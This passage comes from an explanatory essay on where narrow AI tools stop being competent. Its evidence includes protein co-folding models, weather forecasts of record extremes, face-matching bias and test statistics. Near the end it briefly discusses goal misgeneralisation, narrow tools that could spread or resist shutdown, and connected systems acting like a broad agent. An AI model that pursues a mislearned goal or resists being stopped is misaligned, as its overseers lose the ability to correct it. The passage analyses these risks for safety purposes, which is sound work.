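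Škrinjar and colleagues found that these thresholds count many familiar cases as new. Two proteins from the same family can have less than 40 percent of their residues in common and still share a shape, a pocket and a way of binding ligands. Two ligands with quite different fingerprints can also bind in nearly the same pose. A developer who relies on the thresholds will overestimate how well the tool handles new cases, because its successes on familiar ones will be included. In the standard test on which AlphaFold 3 scored well, 87 percent of the complexes had a similarity above 50 to the training data.

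The thresholds can also mislead in the opposite direction. Among systems with a combined similarity of only 30 to 40, the protein shared on average more than 60 percent of its sequence with its closest match in the training data. Someone who looked only at the protein would call these cases familiar and might trust the predictions too much.

Even the better measure gives only a rough boundary. The programs did relatively well on some unfamiliar systems whose ligands resemble molecules that appear often in the archive, such as the cofactors that help many enzymes work. They also failed on some familiar systems. In one case, all four programs built part of a ligand as the mirror image of what the input specified, perhaps reproducing a similar molecule from training. Only Protenix's developers had listed memorisation as an expected limitation.

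In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, on 253 structures of G protein-coupled receptors, a major class of drug targets, from families with no structures in the training data. The program usually predicted the core of the receptor well, but its top-ranked ligand pose was within 2.5 ångströms of the real one in only 37 percent of cases. Accuracy showed no clear relationship with the receptor's sequence identity or the ligand's fingerprint similarity to the training set.

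This conflicts less with the larger study than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues measured receptor and ligand similarity separately, with the same sorts of measure that Škrinjar and colleagues had found inadequate. They also found that Boltz-2 improved mainly on the 73 structures released before its later training cutoff, with no significant gain on the other 180, which is what one would expect from memorisation. Most of the team works for Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software they recommend using alongside Boltz. In both studies, a drug designer using the usual similarity measures could not tell which predictions to trust.

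### Mutations that barely change the prediction

Other researchers have altered proteins to see whether the predictions respond. Masters and colleagues began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three versions, each changing all 11 residues whose side chains touch the ATP. One replaced them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, removing most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. Another replaced them with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that filled the pocket. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

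AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still tended to put the ATP in or near its original pocket, sometimes with physically impossible overlaps between atoms. Masters and colleagues then made the same kinds of change to 285 protein–ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Whichever change they made, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same pose.

An unchanged prediction could still be correct, so the researchers also ran physical simulations of the CDK2 examples. ATP was in its pocket 61 percent of the time with the natural protein and 42 percent with the glycine version, but never with the phenylalanine or swapped versions. The simulations suggest that predicting ATP in the pocket was a mistake for those two versions but may have been reasonable for the glycine version.

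Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the programs' behaviour. Besides the protein's own sequence, most of the programs use information about related proteins, which they look up in databases. After a few mutations, the search is likely to return the same relatives, which leaves much of the input unchanged.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made much larger changes. They mutated 5, 10, 20, 40 and then 70 percent of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should do the most damage. They compared AlphaFold 3's predictions before and after the mutations with the TM-score, which rates the similarity of two overall shapes from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 conventionally means that two structures have the same fold. With 40 percent of the residues mutated,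 single-chain proteins still kept the same predicted fold on average, as did over 40 percent of the multi-chain complexes. Deleting up to 10 percent of the residues also left most single-chain predictions with the same fold.

Feldman and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with its own earlier predictions, so these figures are not error rates. Nobody made the mutated proteins to find out what shape they take, and some might keep their fold. The researchers consider this very unlikely to explain the results across 200 proteins with such destructive mutations, and they are probably right. But a program that changes its prediction more readily isn't necessarily more accurate. The predictions of ESMFold, another structure predictor, changed much more in response to mutations, yet it is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on standard tests.

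Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 proteins that experiments have shown can take more than one fold. They aimed their mutations at the parts known to trigger a switch between folds, and AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original fold until they had changed 40 percent of the residues. This is better evidence of error because scientists have observed the alternative folds, though not necessarily in these exact mutants. The mutation studies give good reason not to use AlphaFold 3 to judge what a mutation does, but they don't cast much doubt on its predictions for natural proteins.

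### What the confidence scores reveal

AlphaFold 3 gives each prediction a confidence score, and a reliable score would let users recognise its failures without knowing where its competence ends. But when Feldman and colleagues mutated a fifth of the residues in the mutation tests, the average score was still 0.62, and users commonly treat anything above 0.6 as high confidence.

Feldman and colleagues also checked the confidence scores against experimentally determined structures of 100 proteins. AlphaFold users typically generate five candidate structures and keep the one with the highest score. AlphaFold 3 scored the most accurate candidate highest only about 25 percent of the time, and AlphaFold 2 did so at most 35 percent of the time. Choosing at random would pick the most accurate candidate 20 percent of the time.

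A wrong choice usually matters little, because the five candidates tend to be almost equally good. On average, a wrong choice by AlphaFold 3 lowered the TM-score by about 0.01. It lowered DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how accurately a prediction joins the chains of a complex, by about 0.03. The worst mistakes lowered the TM-score by up to 0.17 and DockQ by over 0.40.

The confidence scores are better at separating good predictions from bad ones across different proteins. For AlphaFold 3, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Zhang and colleagues had similar success with Boltz, whose poses were correct more than 75 percent of the time when its confidence in the contact between receptor and ligand exceeded 0.95. When Boltz placed a ligand in the main pocket instead of the correct one, its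 confidence was consistently below 0.80.

The same confidence score can mean different things in different programs. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect ligand poses ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix. They then tested the cut-offs on equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, where guessing would be right half the time. Boltz-1's cut-off classified 70 to 90 percent of them correctly, depending on how familiar the systems were, while the other programs' cut-offs stayed below 75 percent.

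Confidence also partly reflects familiarity. Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 tended to be more confident when its training data contained a protein of similar shape, with a correlation of 0.39. The scores are useful evidence about a prediction, but they don't mark out the competence region. Anyone who wants a tool to pass doubtful cases to a person or a simpler system will have to allow for confident errors.

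### How often ordinary users meet these failures

Defenders of these tools can reply that such failures are rare in ordinary use. If a large ring came under attack in one Go game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every such game, its overall loss rate would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points, which most players would never notice. The proteins in the mutation studies are also unusual, because evolution tends to remove changes that destroy a protein's structure.

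AlphaFold's average accuracy remains high on the cases people bring to it. Feldman and colleagues call AlphaFold 3 remarkably accurate for most proteins and applications, especially stable natural proteins. Many new structures closely resemble old ones. In Škrinjar and colleagues' benchmark, 75 percent of the ligands scored above 50 for similarity to the training data.

How reassuring this is depends on who or what chooses the inputs. An opponent who knows about the ring attack can try it in every game, so its rarity in games between ordinary players no longer matters. Drug designers have no opponent, but they often look for molecules and pockets that nobody has studied, which is where co-folding models do worst. They therefore can't infer much about their own projects from a low average error rate across the whole archive.

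Automated design can steer a tool into its failure regions without anyone intending it. Some protein-design programs repeatedly adjust a sequence to improve the structure AlphaFold predicts for it. If the prediction barely changes with the sequence, the program gets little useful guidance and may settle on a protein that scores well but doesn't fold. Feldman and colleagues cite recent work in which a significant share of high-confidence designs failed in the laboratory, and they suggest that this insensitivity is one of the causes.

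## Why is it hard to find where a tool's competence ends?

To find where a tool's competence ends, developers need a description of the inputs it handles poorly, enough test cases of that kind, and a performance measure that suits the tool's users. The Go researchers never found such a description for KataGo's weak positions, and developers of other tools often lack the test cases or the measure as well.

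### Human descriptions and learned patterns

Developers usually start from a written description of the conditions in which a tool will work, and use it to decide what data to collect and what to test. Ryan and McDermid think this is a mistake for trained models, because the description and the model categorize conditions differently. An engineer thinks of a road in terms of its layout, markings, weather and traffic. A neural network receives arrays of numbers and learns whatever patterns in them helped it during training. In one of their examples, an object detector called YOLOv5 labelled a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. A careful engineer describing where a driving system will work might list buses, buildings and fog, but probably not murals.

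Ryan and McDermid expect that writing a more detailed description, testing more unusual cases and collecting more training data will fill a few gaps at best, perhaps with effort out of proportion to the benefit. They also warn that these measures can create false confidence. A team that has tested every combination of road type, weather and lighting in its document has good evidence about those categories, but the model's failures may depend on something the document doesn't mention, as happened in Tempe.

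Ryan and McDermid would still use the human description to design and train the model. Engineers would then use existing methods for testing resilience and detecting unfamiliar inputs to work out where the trained model actually performs well. For each gap, they would check whether another part of the system could make the failure harmless. They would retrain the model only if the gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it, partly because retraining can move the boundary and force them to redesign the safeguards. In use, a monitor would watch for conditions that are difficult for the model, which may not be the ones that are difficult for people, such as fog.

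They admit they are unsure how feasible this is. The main difficulty is translating the results of interrogation into a description that people can use. If engineers learn that a model fails when thousands of its internal values form a certain pattern, they still need to know which streets will produce that pattern. Even so, interrogation could help by producing concrete failures for people to study, much as Pelrine learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games.

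Aviation engineers are instead trying to make the written description good enough. Kaakai and colleagues are contributing to guidance that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing for aircraft products that use machine learning. They treat a domain as a region in a space of measurable parameters. Some describe the environment, such as air temperature or the blur and contrast of a camera image. Others describe the aircraft's motion or the health of its parts. Engineers start with the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work and allocate a portion to each subsystem, continuing down to the trained model.

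At each stage the designers can shrink the domain to match the data. The written domain of the take-off component described earlier extends to 1,300 feet below sea level, but in the example there is too little data from below sea level to train on. The designers therefore give the model only take-offs at or above sea level, and the rest of the component has to handle the others. Engineers also sort the data by its position in the region. They check the model on ordinary points in the interior, on edge cases, where one parameter is at its limit, and on corner cases, where two or more are. A bad reading that looks normal is called an "inlier", such as an altitude of 20,000 feet that a data error turns into 2,000.

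This approach suits inputs like altitude and airspeed. If engineers divide each of two parameters into 100 steps, they can test all 10,000 combinations in simulation. With ten parameters, there would be 10²⁰. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, and its blur, brightness and contrast don't determine what it shows. Kaakai and colleagues allow for missing parameters with their "novelty" category, but engineers can recognise novelty only once they know which parameter they left out. The aviation method could well give a trustworthy boundary for a component with a few physical inputs, but Ryan and McDermid's objection still holds for one that interprets images.

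### Different models with the same test score

Even a thorough test may not show which of many possible models the developers have built. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 is similarly underspecified because it has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one.

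Write $R_P(f)$ for the average error of model *f* on inputs from the training distribution *P*. The models that a test on such inputs cannot tell apart are roughly

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R_P(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon\},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable error and *ε* is a difference too small to matter. Training returns one member of this set. Which one it returns can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights. The members may behave very differently on inputs from outside *P*.

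D'Amour and colleagues tested this on a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random seed used in the last stage of training, and compared them on photographs from four familiar kinds of camera and a fifth kind absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the fifth camera, and the smaller number of test images from it could not easily explain the increase. Two versions estimated the probability of disease almost equally reliably on all four familiar cameras, but differed markedly in reliability on the fifth. A hospital with the fifth camera could get either version, and the standard test would give it no reason to prefer one.

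In a larger experiment with everyday photographs, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, again changing only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

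The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. The accuracy of ten versions of the model varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this. The variation looked systematic for only one type, which made up about a fifth of the test images, and D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

Underspecification differs from a better-known problem, in which a model learns a misleading pattern because it predicts the right answers in the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink did predict cancer in those photographs, so any model that scored as well as possible on them would have used it, and retraining with a new seed would reproduce the fault. With underspecification, retraining may produce some copies that have a fault and others that don't, so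 a hospital that validates one copy learns less than it might expect about the next update, even if the data and the test score are unchanged.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which directly check a particular requirement, such as good performance with a new camera. These tests can distinguish between models that the standard test cannot, but only on requirements that someone has thought to check.

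### What a thousand tests can miss

Testers who can't describe a failure region can still hope to run into it by testing many inputs at random. A short calculation shows how much they can learn this way. Suppose a tool has an unknown probability *p* of failing each test, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row. The probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with it, set this probability to 5 percent and take logarithms:

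$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tool has no failures in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.3 percent.

The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. Demonstrating the jet-engine standard that Tegmark cites, a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour, would take 3 million hours of operation without a failure. That is 342 years for one machine, or about four months for a thousand machines running together. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing alone cannot establish the far lower failure rates that designers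 want from flight-control software. Under the rule of three, demonstrating a rate below one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

Few medical tools need to be that reliable, so the number of tests can look manageable. But an acceptable average can hide a bad region, as it did for the X-ray tool. Consider another invented tool, a scan reader that makes errors on 0.5 percent of ordinary inputs and on 60 percent of inputs in a failure region. If the region makes up 0.1 percent of the test inputs, the total error rate is

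$$0.999 \times 0.5\% + 0.001 \times 60\% \approx 0.56\%.$$

A sample of 1,000 tests will contain no input from the region at all with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 percent. Now suppose a hospital buys the tool, and 5 percent of its scans fall in the region, perhaps because it uses an unusual machine. Its error rate will be

$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 60\% \approx 3.5\%.$$

That is about six times the rate in the test.

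The total number of errors barely reveals the problem. In 1,000 tests, the tool would make 5.6 errors on average, compared with 5 if the region did not exist, and chance alone often moves the count by two or more. Testers need about 3,000 tests, by the rule of three, for a 95 percent chance of including even one input from the region. They need about 5,000 for the same chance of seeing an error there. By then they will also have collected about 25 ordinary errors, and the three or so from the region may not stand out.

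If someone suspects the unusual machine, though, 100 scans from it will produce about 60 errors, enough to make the problem obvious. A small test is enough once people can describe the region to be tested, so much of the difficulty with sample size comes from not knowing how to describe that region.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the tool will meet in use. A thousand scans from 200 patients contain less information than a thousand scans from a thousand patients. If 1,000 tests include nothing from the region, testers can conclude that the region makes up less than about 0.3 percent of inputs where they collected the scans, but they can't infer its share at a hospital with different machines.

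### AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether AI weather models fail on record-breaking extremes, largely because they used different measures of failure. They disagreed even though weather forecasting seems ideal for finding a tool's limits, since researchers can check forecasts within days, all over the world, and test rival models on the same dates.

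*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI models with HRES, a forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that calculates the movement of the atmosphere from physical equations. The AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. For each grid cell and calendar month, the researchers took the most extreme values in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 as the records, then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can break records in many cells at once.

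Most of the AI models beat HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES beat every one of them on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as though each model had a soft cap on its predictions.

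The old record therefore seemed to mark the limit of the models' competence unusually clearly, and users could look it up in advance. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), where Zhang works, co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues chose their test cases by looking at what the weather did, and this can make good forecasts look bad. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain the problem with a simulation. Each observation *Y* is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can predict and a part that nobody can:

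$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tfrac{1}{3}), \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tfrac{2}{3}).$$

The second number in each bracket is the variance, so two thirds of the variation is unpredictable. The best forecaster knows *μ* and forecasts it. A second forecaster, the extremist, also knows *μ* but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of observations |
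|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse overall but looks better on extreme outcomes. When the observation is 2, the unpredictable part supplies two thirds of it on average, so the best forecast averages only 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high and therefore slightly closer. The extremist also predicts high values on many occasions when nothing unusual happens, but a test restricted to extreme outcomes leaves out those false alarms.

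People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, though a higher court later acquitted them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

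The simulation is also relevant to the apparent cap in the AI forecasts, because even the best possible forecast falls short of an observation *y* by an average of 2*y*/3, so its error grows in proportion to how extreme the outcome was. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that a growing shortfall does not prove that a model cannot predict unprecedented weather.

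Selecting cases by outcome can't fully explain HRES's advantage. To address the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the old record, which is the kind of selection Lerch and colleagues recommend. HRES still did better. The dilemma is also weakest when the outcome is highly predictable, as weather is a day or two ahead, and HRES had its largest advantage at that range.

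### Choosing between missed records and false alarms

Another problem is that the two kinds of model made different kinds of forecast. Developers usually train AI models to minimise the average squared error. The best way to do that is to predict the average of all the plausible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. HRES calculates one possible future, which may include a record even when most plausible futures do not.

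Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of measure matters in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhang was also the earlier study's first author. They ran HRES and three AI models on the same weather from 2022 and scored them in several ways. Their figures imply the following errors for every 100 heat records that occurred, averaged over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

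| Model | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally performed best, as in the earlier study. When they used a score that covers every case but concentrates on values beyond the old record, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Finally, they statistically corrected each model's systematic errors and compared how much information remained in the forecasts. HRES had no consistent advantage by that measure.

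In the table, HRES misses 26 fewer heat records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. If all misses are equally bad and all false alarms are equally bad, HRES is the better choice only for someone who considers a miss more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A city that would lose lives in an unexpected heatwave may well prefer HRES, while a power company that pays for extra capacity after every warning may not. Neither could find where Aurora's competence ends without deciding how much each kind of error matters.

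### Forecasts that give probabilities

A probability forecast avoids some of this difficulty because users can set their own threshold for action. Forecasters usually produce one with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent the range of plausible outcomes. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of breaking it is 20 percent. Zhang's team told Physics World that it was extending its tests to AI models that produce probability forecasts.

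Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The score also includes days without records, so overstating the chance of a record makes it worse. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 percent better than the physics-based ensemble and WeatherGen scored 21 percent better.

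The physics-based ensemble also missed more heat records completely. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent were hotter than all of its forecasts, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 percent, but the corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than either AI model.

An ensemble's skill also depends on how developers build it. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made ensembles from single-forecast AI models by slightly altering the starting conditions. These ensembles still performed worse than the physics-based ensemble, and they handled extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. But in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert,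 Allen and colleagues (2026) found useful information about extremes in single AI forecasts. After statistical adjustment, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including record-breaking events. However, the researchers adjusted the forecasts using the same data they tested them on, so forecasters might not do as well on future weather.

### Disagreement about what the weather was

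All these scores compare forecasts with a dataset of the actual weather, and the available datasets differ. Instruments don't cover every grid cell, so researchers rely on reconstructions such as ERA5 or on the starting conditions that the European centre calculates for HRES. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat-record cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble with the HRES data. With ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble did better on some forecasts of heat records.

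This probably also explains part of the original result. Zhang and colleagues had mainly followed the common practice of comparing the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison for forecasts two days ahead, comparing all the models against the same reference each time. All three AI models beat HRES on ERA5's heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES won when the reference was its own starting data. HRES predicted the strength of observed wind records more accurately with either reference, so the claim that AI models struggle with records is better supported for wind than for temperature.

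Weather station measurements offer a partial check, although both reconstructions also use them. Wessel and colleagues found that, at 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19 percent better three and a half days ahead. Both AI ensembles still missed about half the station records completely, while the physics-based one missed 62 to 63 percent. A user who needed warning of nearly every record would not call either AI ensemble competent.

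Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked further beyond the old records, where a model that could not extrapolate should do worst. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one, using ERA5 and a score that combines the probability of a record with its severity. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better at the old record and 55 to 62 percent better at two standard deviations beyond it. The standard deviation here measures how much the monthly maximum varies from year to year. The results for wind were mixed, and one AI ensemble was consistently worse than the physics-based one.

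The AI ensembles' growing advantage on heat came mostly from days when no such record occurred. They raised fewer false alarms than the physics-based ensemble, which predicted these extreme records about eight times too often. When temperatures did go that far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 percent less accurate than the physics-based ones. But there were only 28 such cases in the year, some of them probably neighbouring cells in the same heatwave, and that is too few to show which ensemble would better warn of the next such heatwave.

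## Which parts of the safety argument survive an unknown competence region?

Hidden failures like KataGo's mainly weaken the claim that a fixed task makes errors measurable. The other three claims for narrow tools depend less on knowing where a tool works well. But they are uncertain too, because a tool may be able to do more than its makers state.

### A definition of error without a known error rate

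A fixed task defines what counts as a mistake, so it was clear when KataGo had lost a game or AlphaFold 3 had misplaced a ligand. But developers can calculate the error rate for a kind of input only if they have collected examples of it and think to separate them from other inputs.

A face-matching tool used by British police illustrates the difference. Officers use it to compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office added the tool in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the tool found the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database, according to the department's *Summary* (2025).

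That figure doesn't cover searches for people who are not in the database, where any match is wrong. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, gives the false positive rates for these searches as 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. At those rates, 10,000 searches for each group would produce 4, 400 and 550 false matches respectively. The tool has an adjustable threshold for how similar two faces must be, and according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, these rates apply at a lower setting.

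Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes a dispute over the threshold. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

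This case partly supports the argument from measurability. Because the task was clear, the laboratory could measure the disparity and identify the groups affected, and the Home Office could test a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias. But police had already been using the tool for years. The testers also knew which groups to compare, whereas nobody knew to test KataGo on large rings.

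Police can sometimes measure average errors during use. POST, the UK Parliament's science advice office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the London force's live face-matching cameras in 2024–25 were correct. This count leaves out any wanted people the cameras missed, and ten false alerts are too few for a reliable comparison between groups. Fixing a tool's task therefore lets people measure its errors on groups of inputs they can describe and sample, but not on other inputs.

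### When limits on actions are enough

The claim about limited actions holds up better, because a worst-case bound requires no error rate. Its value depends on how bad the worst case is. Let *H* be the harm from a tool's worst possible output in a given setting, *p* the probability of a bad output, and *r* the average harm per use that people will tolerate. If good outputs do no harm, the average harm is at most *pH*, so the tool is acceptable when

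$$pH \le r.$$

If *H* is no greater than *r*, this holds even when every output is bad, so nobody needs to know the competence region. Otherwise, people need evidence that *p* is below *r*/*H*, which takes about 3*H*/*r* independent tests without a failure, by the rule of three. The invented figures that follow measure harm by the number of people killed or seriously injured.

| Tool | Worst harm from one output | Tolerated average harm per use | Tests without a failure |
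|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | 0 | Any | None |
| Scan reader | 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Aircraft controller | 150 | 1 in 10 million | 4.5 billion |

Even if the film recommender misjudges every viewer, it only wastes their time. The harm from any one recommendation is therefore small, but a service that makes millions of them can spread that harm widely, especially if it makes the same mistake for everyone.

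The scan reader can only flag a scan or leave it unflagged, but either output can harm a patient if it is wrong. The hospital can't remove either one without making the tool useless, so it has to rely on the tool's competence or on some other check. Even 6,000 tests without an error would be good evidence only for scans like those tested.

Testing alone cannot show that the aircraft controller is safe, because 4.5 billion test flights would take more than a century at the airlines' current rate of roughly 40 million flights a year. Engineers could limit how far the controller may move the aircraft's control surfaces, but a limit loose enough to permit a landing may also permit a crash. Even doing nothing can be fatal near the ground. Restricting a tool to a short list of actions therefore cannot replace evidence of competence when one wrong output can be catastrophic and no permitted action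 is reliably safe.

Physical limits can help in less extreme cases. After the Tempe crash, Uber lowered its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which cut the car's maximum kinetic energy by 69 percent because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. That reduction holds however the software classifies a pedestrian. The lower speed makes a collision less severe, though still potentially fatal.

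Any limit on the harm a tool can do also depends on how people use its output. Relins and Birks point out that a summary written for administrative convenience becomes more consequential if a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found some investigators did not know that the tool's face matches were not evidence. The tool can't arrest anyone, but it could still contribute to a wrongful arrest, and a list of its permitted outputs would not have revealed that risk.

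The claim that simple systems suit safety engineering holds under the same conditions. Simple components are also easier to replace, as with the Home Office's new face-matching program. But the replacement will need new tests, because a program with the same kinds of input and output can make different mistakes.

### Does preventing loss of control require only a lack of broad ability?

The hidden failures in Go do not weaken the claim about loss of control. When a program misjudges a ring of stones, this shows that it is worse at Go than people thought, but does not suggest that it is more capable in any other domain.

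A narrow agent may still pursue the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training and safety tests but different behaviour in use. A delivery robot, for example, might learn to go to blue doors because every correct address in training had a blue door. Its operators may not discover this until it visits the wrong house, but they can still collect and retrain it, because the robot would need other abilities to evade them.

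Some of those abilities could be narrow. The Morris worm of 1988, a short program with no general intelligence, copied itself across thousands of computers and spread much faster than its author apparently intended. A learned tool that specialised in breaking into computers might be similarly hard to stop if its operators let it act on a network. Narrowness is therefore reassuring only when the tool's speciality doesn't include spreading or resisting shutdown.

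Developers can also recreate breadth by connecting narrow tools. If one tool writes code, another plans and a third converses with people, the combination might have broad ability even though no single tool does. Bengio and colleagues warn about separate systems colluding, but deliberately connecting systems could create a similar problem without any collusion. Anyone who relies on a lack of broad ability needs to show that the whole connected system lacks it.

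### When the intended skill is dangerous

A tool can also be dangerous because it does its stated task well. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on general AI, but argues that other catastrophic risks do not. A malicious expert could misuse a model whose only strong skills were in biology. Large cyberattacks would not require general intelligence either.

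Even a perfect match between the stated envelope and the competence region would offer little protection against misuse. Greater accuracy could make misuse easier, and a description such as "for designing proteins" does not distinguish helpful proteins from harmful ones. Aguirre recognises this problem by placing an expert virology system in a stricter tier.

Developers usually test whether a biological tool helps with its intended research, so they may know little about how much it would help someone with harmful aims. Its failures might hinder that person as well as legitimate researchers, but nobody can rely on this without testing it. Causing harm would also still take materials and practical skill. These obstacles reduce the risk for reasons unrelated to the tool's narrow scope, and the most useful safeguards may be controls on who can use it.

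### Why some narrow skills need broad training

The obvious way to avoid unwanted abilities is to train a tool only on data for its task. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates when this works. Its results complicate Tegmark's case for tool AI, discussed earlier.

In one experiment, researchers trained small neural networks on strings of ones and zeros. In each simple task, the network had to output whether a particular set of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A harder task combined the bits from four simple tasks and asked whether all 16 together contained an odd or even number of ones. The network had to learn which of the string's 64 task bits mattered.

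If $p_i$ is 1 when group *i* contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, the answer to the harder task is

$$y = p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus p_3 \oplus p_4,$$

where ⊕ combines the values to give 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that has learned the simple tasks therefore only needs to combine four results. Without them, it has to find the right 16 bits at once. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Partial progress is no help, because someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits still can't tell whether the total is odd or even.

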